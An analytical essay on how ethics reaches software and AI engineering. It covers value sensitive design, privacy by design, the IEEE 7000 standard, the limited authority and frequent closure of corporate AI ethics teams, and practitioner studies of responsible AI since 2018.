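
| Condition | What it means for a cookie |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The user gets accurate information about the likely benefits and harms |
| Comprehension | The user interprets that information correctly |
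| Voluntariness | Nobody controls or coerces the user |
| Competence | The user has the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent |
| Agreement | The user has a clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw later |

In a first technical investigation, the team checked how well Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had met these conditions since 1995. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more options for refusing them. But in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user. Neither browser explained a cookie's purpose or its possible benefits and harms. Internet Explorer users who objected to third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.

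The team then altered Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. They added a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. A user could ignore the list, glance at it while reading, or click on an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it.

The team did its empirical work alongside the programming and found a problem that the five conditions had missed. If a browser keeps interrupting people about trivial cookies, they may become too numb to pay attention to an important request. If the interruptions become unbearable, they will accept or refuse everything automatically. The team therefore added a sixth condition, minimal distraction, to its definition of consent. The problem is now familiar from website consent banners, but the researchers described it well before such banners were common.

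Friedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept. It showed that the method could produce working changes to mainstream software, but it did not show that a browser company would ship them. The redesign was also limited because a browser can detect who set a cookie but not what that company will do with the data. Full disclosure would have required help from the same businesses whose cookies users might want to refuse.

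### Privacy by design

Ann Cavoukian, for many years the privacy commissioner of Ontario, popularised the phrase "privacy by design". She wanted organisations to prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them, and to make the most protective setting the default. Her advice is sound, but an engineer must still work out how to apply it, much as with Mason's imperative. The Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman made it more practical by translating privacy into eight design strategies. A team might apply them to the clinic's booking app like this.

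| Strategy | In the booking app |
|---|---|
| Minimise | Do not ask for the patient's location |
| Hide | Encrypt the reason for the visit so that the hosting company cannot read it |
| Separate | Keep appointments and payments in different databases |
| Aggregate | Show managers the number of bookings per week, without names |
| Inform | Tell patients what the clinic stores and why |
| Control | Let patients correct or delete their details |
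| Enforce | Write a privacy policy and block staff who have no need to open records |
| Demonstrate | Log each time someone opens a record, so that an auditor can check |

A programmer could add most of these rows directly to a task list. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) notes that other researchers have since divided Hoepman's strategies into more specific tactics, partly to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires privacy by design.

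Privacy by design is easier to apply than value sensitive design because the team doesn't have to decide which value to protect, but the team still has to decide how much privacy protection is enough. For example, a product manager who wants location data for marketing can argue that storing each patient's postcode instead of a full address counts as data minimisation.

The legal duty also makes it hard to tell how many companies use the method by choice. Spiekermann (2021), in *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, writes that people in technical departments often deal with ethics only when they can no longer ignore a problem, such as a security gap found in an audit or a demand under data protection law. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits what engineers told Widder and colleagues about raising concerns.

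### Seventeen complete projects in twenty years

The best count of value sensitive design projects comes from Winkler and Spiekermann's *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (2018). They searched four large academic libraries and the method's website for work published between 1996 and 2016, and found 229 publications.

| What the publication did | Number |
|---|---|
| Applied none of the three investigations | 106 |
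| Only analysed the meaning of values | 63 |
| Contributed to a single technique | 22 |
| Developed technology using all three investigations | 17 |
| Proposed an extension of the method | 11 |
| Not accessible | 10 |

Only about 7% of the publications developed a technology with the complete method. The 17 projects included the Mozilla redesign, a travel aid for people who are deaf and blind, and a phone system for parents who want to monitor their teenagers. Many of the other publications may have been useful, but computer ethics' preference for conceptual work seems to have extended to its main design method.

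Winkler and Spiekermann did not count how many of the 17 projects took place in companies or led to a finished product. At least one, a 2007 study of a company's software for sharing knowledge among its staff, had a corporate setting. A University of Washington reading list includes another industry project, from 2006, on a privacy addendum for open-source licences. It is subtitled "Value Sensitive Design in industry", which suggests that such projects were unusual enough for the setting to be worth mentioning.

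In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) credited value sensitive design with "over 200 case studies". That figure is hard to reconcile with their own earlier review, unless they were counting publications of every kind.

*Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026) calls the method widely adopted in human-computer interaction research, with uses in healthcare, public transport and education, but that doesn't show that engineers have adopted it. The method is meant to turn abstract values into concrete requirements, but a recent systematic review cited in *Designing Value-Based Platforms* found only two studies on how to do this.

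### The IEEE 7000 standard

Spiekermann and others tried to close the gap with a formal standard, IEEE 7000, which the engineering society IEEE launched in September 2021 after five years of work. Companies already use standards to organise their engineering, so a standard had a better chance of reaching them than another article in an ethics journal.

The process begins with a description of the planned system and where people will use it. The project team and a broad group of stakeholders then answer three questions, each taken from a school of moral philosophy. The utilitarian question is what good and harm would follow if people used the system on a large scale. The question from virtue ethics is what the system would do to the character of the people it affects. The question from duty ethics is which principles the team members think society must not lose.

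One of Spiekermann's examples is an app that tracks where older customers are in a fashion shop. Customers valued help, so "helpfulness" became a core value, and quick access to staff was one of its component qualities. The team would then write an "ethical value requirement", for instance that a customer who presses the help button meets an assistant within two minutes, and list the threats to that requirement with a remedy for each. If the threat is that too few assistants are on duty, the remedy is to hire more, which is outside the programmers' control. A register links every value to its requirements and remedies, so that anyone can later check why the team built a feature or left it out.

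Before writing the requirements, executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. The criteria include whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation treats people merely as a means, and whether it can commit to the priorities in its business mission. They must also consider laws and existing ethical guidelines.

Spiekermann also uses the shop example as evidence against ready-made lists of values. Students who had read such a list named privacy as the app's most important ethical issue. Another group, who had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to older customers, found that helpfulness mattered most and that customers cared less about privacy if they got help in return. The comparison is suggestive, but the groups differed in two ways. The second group may have noticed helpfulness because they met the customers, and might have done so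 even if they had read the list.

### Who uses the standard

Most published uses of IEEE 7000 have a link to Austria, where Spiekermann works. Her university, WU Vienna, reports in *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* that BMW and UNICEF have successfully tested the standard, that the City of Vienna has put it on its strategy agenda, and that more than 250 students have learned the method since 2021. A case study in IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* series describes how msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy, used the standard in workshops for a business system with an AI assistant. The client was a large private education provider, and its works council took part in the workshops. Another case study in the series covers a public data hub in Tyrol, which won an Austrian award in 2025.

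Austrian Standards, the national standards body, began certifying people in the method in July 2024, and 43 professionals had qualified within nine months. The American licensing exam for software engineers had a slower start, but 43 people are still very few. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism*, the certificate is for people who can support AI projects. It does not guarantee that any particular product meets the standard.

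These examples probably undercount the standard's users, since companies don't have to announce that they follow it. But more than three years after the standard's launch, *How to Turn Ethical Values Into System Requirements* (Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann, 2025) still referred to its "early adoption". The accounts of success also come mostly from the standard's developers, its publisher and consultants who sell the work. They show that a willing organisation can use IEEE 7000, but provide little evidence about unwilling ones.

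### Time and short release cycles

Many software teams plan their work in cycles of about two weeks and release small changes continually. Finding the people a product affects, interviewing them and agreeing on what they value can easily take longer than a cycle, and during that time the team has nothing to show its manager. Value sensitive design also relies on repeated revision, so in principle it should suit these teams, but even researchers, who have no customers waiting, seldom repeated its steps. Only four of the 17 complete projects reported going back and forth between the investigations as the Mozilla team did.

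A team that postpones this work until it has time may find that it can no longer change much. The designers of IEEE 7000 tested their approach in four case studies, including one with a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, according to *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020). The start-up had already fixed its business purpose, and Spiekermann and Winkler report that its managers were only somewhat willing to change it. They warn that an existing product could need heavy investment and perhaps a new architecture. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people, estimated that the approach would change 80–85% of how one designs a system. He also said he would definitely use it again, but his estimate would probably put off a manager with a release due next month.

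### Whose values win

Friedman's broad definition of a value causes problems when people disagree. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) repeats the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits's objection that designers who only ask stakeholders what they value cannot tell moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". A patient's wish for privacy and a marketing director's wish for location data would both count as values. Manders-Huits wanted designers to adopt an explicit ethical theory. That would help them explain their choices, but they would still have to choose among conflicting theories.

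Agreeing on a value's name may not settle the design either. *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025) cites research in which Western and Islamic interpretations of the same value led to very different designs. Outside software, *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) considers the method for power plants and still finds it challenging to select and weigh a community's values fairly.

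The method's supporters have one structured way to handle conflicts between values, called value dams and flows, which researchers developed in the 2007 corporate project. A value dam is a feature that some people strongly oppose, even if they are few, and designers should avoid it. A value flow is a feature that many people want, and designers should try to include it. If five patients in a hundred strongly object to location tracking, designers should leave it out, even if the other 95 don't mind. This is a sensible way to protect minorities, but somebody still has to decide whether five objections are enough and whether the marketing department's views count. Seven of the 17 complete projects acknowledged that values could conflict, but only the one that introduced this technique described a reproducible way to handle such conflicts.

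Under IEEE 7000, executives and stakeholder representatives together rank values by their importance to the organisation. Executives have an advantage in that discussion. In the shop example, customers ranked helpfulness first, and outside rules such as data protection law would push privacy back up the list. The Scandinavian unions had a better way to settle whose values prevailed, because they could bargain for their own.

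### Benefits without a measure, costs without an owner

A manager who pays for weeks of interviews will want to know what the company gained. Spiekermann and Winkler report that their approach uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. For the telemedicine start-up, students listed 54 possible harms and 63 possible benefits. These lists measure awareness of possible effects, but not how many of the harms would have happened, how serious they were, or how many the company went on to prevent. In 2018, Winkler and Spiekermann called for best practices whose long-term effects researchers have evaluated.

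Designers can measure particular values. The Mozilla team could have tested, before and after the redesign, what share of users correctly explained what a red cookie was. But a score for informed consent cannot be added to one for helpfulness, so a company has no single figure to compare with the cost of a delay.

Usually nobody is responsible for covering the cost. IEEE 7000 creates the post of Value Lead, a person with knowledge of both ethics and engineering who guides the process, but specifies that this is not "the person in charge of ethics". Everyone shares the responsibility, which is meant to stop engineers from leaving ethics to a specialist but also means that no single department has to find the money. Spiekermann points out that technical departments have a strong interest in security because a breach hurts the company as well as its users. Removing the location field from the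 booking app, by contrast, benefits patients but deprives the product manager of data.

Using IEEE 7000 can also raise costs because an organisation may have to drop suppliers that refuse to open their systems to inspection, or build the missing part itself. Spiekermann and Winkler accept that not every investor will pay for this.

### Lighter versions and user research

Defenders of these methods reply that a team doesn't have to use all of them at once. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 techniques, including short stories about how a technology might affect people's lives. *Guide for co-creation of ethical software* (Dullaert and Lämmerhirt, 2026) reduces value sensitive design to six steps, from choosing a case and identifying stakeholders to resolving tensions and changing the design. The Bavarian research institute bidt has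 run a project on fitting ethical reflection into agile development, which proceeds in short cycles.

These versions deal fairly well with the problem of time. A team could spend an hour of each planning meeting on one feature and ask who might object to it. The versions do less to address priorities and cost, because shortening a workshop doesn't give its participants more authority. At msg Plaut, the client supported the workshops from the beginning, and a works council could speak for the staff.

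Another reply is that the central practice of these methods has already spread. Many software companies now employ people to interview users and watch them try prototypes, as the Scandinavian researchers did with typographers. Participatory design deserves some credit for this, but so do psychology and ergonomics, which had their own traditions of testing equipment on people.

Mostly the technique seems to have spread. User researchers normally study customers and usually work on a question the company has chosen, while value sensitive design also covers people who never use the product, such as a teenager whose parents install a monitoring app. Dullaert and Lämmerhirt warn that ordinary user research may miss deeper concerns, because a preference does not reveal why someone cares about something.

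The cookie example shows how easily a company can adopt the technique without the ethics. Friedman's team tested its designs on users to make consent more meaningful without wearing people out. A company can run very similar tests to find the wording and button colour that get the most people to click "accept", and both would count as user research. The company applies the ethics only if it learns that people misunderstand its banner and rewrites it, knowing that fewer of them will then agree.

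## Corporate ethics teams and their authority

A clearer cookie banner may cost a company money, so someone inside the company has to argue for it. Large technology companies began hiring people to make such arguments from about 2016. In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practice for the industry. In 2018, the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users. Facebook hired the political theorist Chloé Bakalar for its Responsible AI team in May 2019, according to *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), a Chinese essay on Silicon Valley's ethicists.

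Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, called the new staff "ethics owners", after the corporate slang for the person responsible for getting a project done across the company. They interviewed 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most interviewees led teams and had technical backgrounds. One had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guide for screening out problematic corporate customers, which is far more specific than most of what computer ethics had offered industry.

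Nearly all of the 17 interviewees said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Another motive was fear of losing money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was already warning investors that ethical problems with AI could hurt its revenue. One interviewee remarked that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. This is a good reason to hire an ethicist, but it suggests that executives will weigh her advice against the losses it might prevent, which could make it hard for her to argue against harms that nobody outside the company would notice.

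Companies also didn't know where to put ethics owners. Legal departments, content moderation, product design and corporate social responsibility all had some claim to the work, and ethics owners debated whether to report to a technical executive or to someone like the chief lawyer.

### From review to launch

Suppose a large company is adding speech recognition to a clinic's booking app. A reviewer on its responsible AI team finds that the software misunderstands 5% of requests from most patients, but 20% from patients with certain accents. She recommends recording more people with those accents and retraining the model, which would delay the release by six weeks. This case is invented, but *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews to describe the obstacles that reviewers like her face.

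| Stage | What the reviewer needs | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A request from the product team, preferably before it trains the model | The product manager |
| Test | Time from the engineers who understand the model | The engineers or their manager |
| Recommendation | Money for recordings and six more weeks | The product manager |
| Appeal | A vice-president willing to hold up a colleague's launch | Any vice-president she asks |
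| Launch | A new release date | The executives who set the old one |

Everyone in the last column can overrule the reviewer. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with stricter rules, which required an impact assessment at the start of every project and a committee's approval for any use the committee classed as sensitive. Under those rules, the product manager cannot skip the review or ignore its result, although the committee's members may still answer to the executives who want the product released.

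Google (2026) says that experts review its AI launches to confirm that they meet its standards. The protection this gives users depends on whether the experts can block a launch.

Twitter and Microsoft responded differently to recommendations from their ethics teams. In 2020, Twitter users complained that the software that cropped photos for previews seemed to select white faces over Black ones. The company's machine learning ethics team tested it and found a modest bias towards white people and a larger one towards women. In May 2021, Twitter began showing most photos on its mobile app uncropped. At Microsoft in 2022, the Ethics and Society team warned that a new image generator could copy the styles of living artists and damage their livelihoods. One of the team's two main proposals was to block prompts that named those artists. Former employees told the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft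 adopted neither proposal before it released the tool in test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool in response to the team's memo. Both accounts could be true if the company made some other change.

Twitter's decision was easier. Users had already found the problem, and showing uncropped photos probably cost the company little or nothing. Blocking artists' names would have stopped an image generator from doing something many people wanted.

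### Decoupling

When a company publishes principles and then launches products much as before, sociologists call it decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice, or between that practice and its intended results. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate to outsiders, while the people inside carry on with their usual work. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a plan for better teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

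The gap between policy and practice is the simpler form. The company promises to test its products for fairness, but nobody tests the speech feature, so the promise never reaches adoption, one of the four levels of influence.

Decoupling of means from ends occurs when staff follow a policy but it achieves little. For example, a team may run a fairness test on an appointment-booking system, file the report and launch on time without changing any decision, even though patients with certain accents still can't book. This is harder for a journalist to expose than a missing test because the company can produce the paperwork when asked.

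Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in 2012 that it was becoming common for organisations to carry out policies that do little to achieve their stated goals. When the public demands transparency, a company that openly ignores its own policy looks dishonest, so it has a reason to carry out the policy whether or not it works. They expected this to happen most often where results are hard to measure, where employees champion a cause from outside the organisation, and where the organisation faces conflicting demands, all of which are true of AI ethics.

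Ali and colleagues therefore considered AI ethics a prime candidate for decoupling of means from ends, in which people follow procedures that have no effect, but some of their own evidence points to the simpler form, in which people don't follow the procedures at all. They asked ten product managers they knew at Big Tech companies about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. In another interview, a director bristled at the suggestion that he might consult his company's fairness team. He said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. Six replies from personal contacts are very weak evidence of how common it is for staff to have no dealings with these teams.

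Decoupling can occur without anyone lying, because the executive who signs the principles may sincerely support them and never find out what happened to the speech test.

### Launch dates, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25 to find out why good intentions had led to so little. Most of the interviewees were current or former ethics staff, but four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Many others declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants would not allow a recording. It is hard to know which way this skewed the results, because frustrated people may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have signed the strictest agreements.

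Product teams were generally agreeable and often said they would be happy to help, and few interviewees described open hostility. But teams had less time to help as a launch date approached. Executives set these dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided how to use the time and money available. One former ethics worker recalled teams telling her they had no time because "we have to get to launch".

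Ethics staff did better when teams consulted them while a product was still an idea, but teams often waited until they had trained the model. Including more accents in the booking app's first recordings might take a few days, while adding them after training takes six weeks. A late review makes the ethicist look responsible for a delay that an earlier review could have avoided.

One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make "a better product". This approach should work well for speech recognition, since a feature that misrecognizes patients' speech is clearly worse. It would be less useful to someone who wants to remove location tracking that helps the marketing department.

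Performance measures were the next barrier. Many companies judge teams by a few "North Star" numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and base promotions on them. Ethics results rarely fit these measures, because a company can't count the harms it prevented the way a product manager can count extra clicks within a week. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that it would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing its platform down. He never saw evidence strong enough to persuade anyone.

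Some engineers were willing to test their models for fairness but wanted to know what score to aim for, such as 80% or 85%. Ethics staff often had no answer, because the law set no standard and the right number depended on what fairness meant for that product. Their reluctance to name a number was intellectually honest, but without one, engineers couldn't tell whether a model had passed. For the speech feature, the company could decide that no group of patients may have an error rate more than twice the average. That limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would give engineers a specific target that critics could dispute.

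Frequent reorganisations were especially disruptive for ethics staff, who relied on favours from engineers and managers who had come to trust them. After a reorganisation, they had to earn the trust of new colleagues. A product manager also loses time when teams are rearranged, but she keeps her authority over the product. One intern had three bosses in three months and struggled to learn what earlier staff had already tried.

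Outside reviewers run into similar trouble. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. An auditor whose clients had adopted 49 recommendations and rejected one would count towards the 80%, so the figure does not show what share of recommendations companies ignore. Most experienced accountants or building inspectors could probably also remember advice that a client ignored. To show that companies take AI audits less seriously than other kinds, a survey would need to compare the share of recommendations that clients adopt in each field.

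### Who carries the risk

When a company's procedures can't stop a launch, an individual employee has to try. One interviewee, called Dave in the study, had started the AI ethics work at his company and left when he realised he might have to become a whistleblower. He would be the one to find any serious problem that appeared shortly before a launch, and he had no protection if he spoke up. He thought companies underestimated the pressure on people who had to tell a team that its product should be cancelled but were often too junior to make that decision.

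The engineers Widder and colleagues studied faced similar risks when they objected, but they could keep quiet and still do the rest of their jobs. Ethics workers are employed to raise objections. Doing this well may annoy managers whose help they will need later, but they may achieve nothing if they try to keep everyone happy.

Several interviewees said the risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work because they had experienced discrimination themselves. A woman of colour who had worked at several technology companies described having to answer hostile comments with diplomacy and grace. Complaining may therefore be especially risky for her, even at companies that rely on her to notice unfairness.

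### Beliefs that shape the advice

Metcalf and colleagues thought that three long-standing beliefs in Silicon Valley might absorb its new commitment to ethics: meritocracy, technological solutionism and market fundamentalism. *Ethics in Silicon Valley*, DataEthics.eu's short summary of their article, defines meritocracy as giving power to the most skilled people and solutionism as trusting technology to solve broad social problems. Market fundamentalism is, roughly, the belief that markets best determine what a company should do.

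A meritocrat would expect the engineers who built the booking app's speech feature to be the best judges of it, which leaves patients little say. A solutionist would retrain the model but might not think of keeping a receptionist to answer the phone. Someone who trusts the market would delay the launch only if the better version would earn more.

It is hard to tell how much these beliefs matter, because a manager without them would still have a launch date to meet. They probably have more effect on what ethics staff think is worth proposing. Several people told Ali and colleagues about problems best solved by leaving AI out of the feature. An ethics team may learn not to suggest this often if it depends on product managers for its budget and its colleagues see technology as the answer to most problems.

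### Closures and moves since 2020

Companies have broken up or relocated many of these teams, usually while saying that their commitment to responsible AI was unchanged.

| Date | Company | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google | Timnit Gebru, joint leader of its Ethical AI team, lost her job | It had accepted her resignation |
| September 2022 | Meta | It disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people | Most would do similar work elsewhere in the company |
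| November 2022 | Twitter | It laid off nearly all of its machine learning ethics team | It was losing more than $4 million a day |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | It laid off the remainder of its Ethics and Society team | It had added responsible AI staff in product teams and a central office |
| November 2023 | Meta | It split up its Responsible AI team, sending most members to work on generative AI | They would continue to support responsible AI across the company |
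| July 2026 | OpenAI | Its head of ethics left, as the press reported in August | Ethics does not belong to one person or team |
| September 2026 | Google | Date set for moving about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs | Uniting its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence |

Gebru's dispute with Google was over a research paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from their training text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set out conditions for staying, and Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru says she was fired. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had gone to internal reviewers only a day before its deadline and overlooked relevant work. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other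 leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Gebru's departure worried people well beyond Google. Many of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed two years later mentioned her as proof of how risky their work could be.

Twitter's explanation that it needed to save money is at least partly believable, since Elon Musk had just bought the company and was dismissing about half of its staff. But the company dismissed nearly all of its ethics team, so saving money does not fully explain the choice. Microsoft's team shrank before it closed, from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, according to Platformer.

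Google has repeatedly reorganised its responsibility staff. In 2022 it moved its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed products, into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Google said the move would make governance more centralised, while some members feared they would end up protecting the company more than its users. In early 2024, according to OODA Loop's summary of that article, the team lost its leader and Google restructured it, promising that the work would continue in a stronger form. That April, Google moved a different group of responsible AI staff into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*.

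Less than two and a half years later, Google announced that DeepMind's AI responsibility team would move out again, into global affairs, which also handles lobbying. The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that some feared the move would hurt their ability to spot risks in new models.

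The move has some merit, because auditors shouldn't normally report to the people they audit, and a team outside DeepMind may find it easier to criticise DeepMind's models. But the reviewers will now share a division with lobbyists, who would rather not have to explain to legislators that Gemini gave useful advice on nerve agents. DeepMind was also losing some of its independence, as three of its engineers told Fortune (2026), so staying there might not have protected the team for long.

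Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, promised that its work, its size and its access to DeepMind and computing power would stay the same, and that Google would continue to support outside publication of its research (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). These promises are more useful than the usual statement of commitment because staff will be able to tell in a year whether she kept them.

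Chloé Bakalar moved from Meta to OpenAI in August 2025 and left in July 2026, according to *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026). A person familiar with her role said that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company did not plan to replace her directly. OpenAI said that several of the research teams that build its models already consider ethics.

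Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all argued in some form that ethics should be part of everybody's work. The developers of IEEE 7000 had said much the same when they refused to put one person in charge of it. The argument has some merit, since an ethicist who sits with a product team can raise concerns before the team trains a model, which is what many of Ali's interviewees wanted. However, she may then report to the product manager she has to oppose, and sitting with the team doesn't give her the power to stop a launch. If the company does not replace her when she leaves, the ethics work may fall to engineers who have the same deadlines as before.

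The list is also a poor guide to how much ethics work companies do overall. The press covers a team's closure more readily than its growth, and Microsoft may well have hired more people elsewhere, as it claimed. The list is better evidence that ethics teams are unstable. Ali and colleagues mention continual reform as one expected result of decoupling, because an organisation under outside pressure can keep changing its structure without changing its priorities. Google's record looks much like this pattern.

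### Reputation or lack of authority?

Critics often call corporate ethics teams "ethics washing", meaning that companies set them up to look responsible. The timing supports this criticism, since the hiring boom followed a run of scandals, and the ethics owners themselves said that outside pressure had created their jobs. Popov argues that chief ethicists bring a company academic prestige but receive no real power.

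A more charitable reading is that executives sincerely wanted better products but never gave their ethicists authority over anyone else. If they wanted only a good image, it seems odd that they hired people who would criticise the industry in public, or that Twitter let its team publish evidence of bias in its own software. Some of the work also reached engineers. DeepMind hired the political philosopher Iason Gabriel in 2017, and his team's research on flattery by chatbots has influenced how Google trains Gemini, according to 虎嗅网's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), a Chinese profile of him. DeepMind also uses his team's framework for judging a model's behaviour by the interests of its users, its developers and society. A team kept only for appearances would not have influenced training, although the profile gives no example of a release that Google changed as a result.

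Most of the available evidence can't settle the matter, because managers would ignore many recommendations under either reading, though not the same ones. A company that cares about its image would probably make improvements that outsiders would notice, even at some expense, and neglect cheap ones that nobody would see. A sincere company with a weak ethics team would probably make the cheap improvements anyway and resist the expensive ones.

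| Recommendation | If the aim is reputation | If the team is sincere but weak |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, and outsiders would notice | Adopted | Adopted |
| Cheap, and nobody outside would notice | Mostly ignored | Adopted |
| Expensive, and outsiders would notice | Often adopted | Mostly rejected |
| Expensive, and nobody outside would notice | Rejected | Rejected |

Twitter's uncropped photos belong in the first row, so they fit both readings. The artists' names at Microsoft probably belong in the third row, since artists were bound to notice. If the former employees' account is accurate, the rejection suggests a weak team more than a company obsessed with its image, but one disputed case is weak evidence. A proper test would need a company's complete log of recommendations, with the estimated cost of each and the product manager's response.

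How executives respond when they learn that voluntary reviews are failing may also show whether they want the reviews to work. Executives who do should be willing to make reviews compulsory and let a committee delay a launch, as a few companies have, while those who mainly want to be seen reviewing products have no reason to go that far. The committee could still become a formality, so the number of launches it has delayed or changed is a better measure of its influence than the number it has reviewed.

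Reputation probably explains why many companies created these teams when they did, and lack of authority explains more of what happened to them afterwards. Both explanations can apply to the same company because its executives may differ. One may approve an ethics team to reassure the public, another may believe in it, and a third may launch the product without reading the team's report. A chief executive who sincerely supports the team could fix its lack of authority fairly quickly by letting reviewers delay a release. If the company's main concern is reputation, reviewers will influence only what outsiders can see, which normally excludes the confidential log of rejected recommendations.

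## Practitioner studies of responsible AI since 2018

Researchers have interviewed, surveyed and occasionally watched the people who build AI products to find out how they practice responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and safety. The presence or absence of an ethics team is not a reliable sign of whether a company's product teams do this work, such as testing their models for bias. These studies offer the best evidence that engineers have taken up more of it since about 2018.

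### Finland in 2019

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, a study from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, reports interviews with six people at five companies, which ranged from firms with fewer than 25 staff to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six thought it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, but all six said their AI development practices did not do so.

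The companies did deal with some ethical matters under other names. Four of the five could trace who had decided what during development, through records or other means, and a healthcare software firm had removed features to make its system more predictable. One chief technology officer avoided the word "ethics" because people understood it differently and could dismiss it as irrelevant to them. The respondents were less consistent about users. They thought users would gain little from technical details, but expected them to judge the system's suggestions critically and take responsibility for the result.

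Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Implementing Ethics in AI*, interviewed eight people from three Finnish healthcare projects. The developers had several ways to find bugs but none to follow up their worries about a product's social effects. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury. A data analyst working on a tool to detect social marginalisation admitted that the tool might affect how a region distributed its funds, but added that "no one is going to die because of it".

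On that project, transparency was a formal requirement, and the team used only algorithms it understood in depth. The other two teams, one building a speech-based diagnostic tool and the other an indoor navigation tool, had no such requirement and used other companies' components without knowing how they worked. Three projects are too few to prove anything, but the difference suggests that a formal requirement may influence engineers more than a general belief that transparency matters.

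### A review of 161 studies

The most complete account of what has happened since 2018 is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026). They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched four computer science databases and several broader ones, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers whose researchers had collected evidence from people in industry about their work on AI. This ruled out papers that only presented a new tool and studies of software ethics in general.

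The search covered the period from 2018, when most technology companies began to take the subject seriously, to August 2025. The earliest of the 161 papers are two from 2019, and 107 appeared in 2023 or later, including 49 in 2024.

Interviews were by far the most common method, appearing in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work, and only two reported controlled experiments. The review therefore mostly summarizes what practitioners told researchers about themselves and their employers.

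### What changed

Deng and colleagues found a fairly clear difference between studies published up to 2022 and those published since.

| | Up to 2022 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers saw no connection between their work and fairness or explainability | Practitioners outside responsible AI roles often recognise these issues |
| Fairness testing | Usually absent, or begun by a keen individual or after a public incident | Some companies have set procedures and specialist staff |
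| Documentation | Often missing or piecemeal | More standardised, and part of some employees' performance targets |
| Toolkits | Many participants first heard of them from the researchers | Some teams use them routinely and adapt them |

Fairness testing means checking whether a system gives systematically worse results to some groups of people. In the early studies, developers found biases by chance or raised them in "water cooler conversations". By 2024, some developers tested routinely, especially where their company supported it. The performance targets are also a change, because the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had complained that their results rarely counted in the measures that decided promotions.

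Some of the change may come from who took part in the studies. Suppose a company had 1,000 engineers and no responsible AI staff in 2019, and had added 20 specialists by 2024. A researcher looking for people who work on responsible AI would find the specialists, who would describe established procedures even if the 1,000 engineers worked as before. Some of the recent evidence on fairness testing does come from specialists. Volunteers, whether specialists or not, are also more likely to care about the subject.

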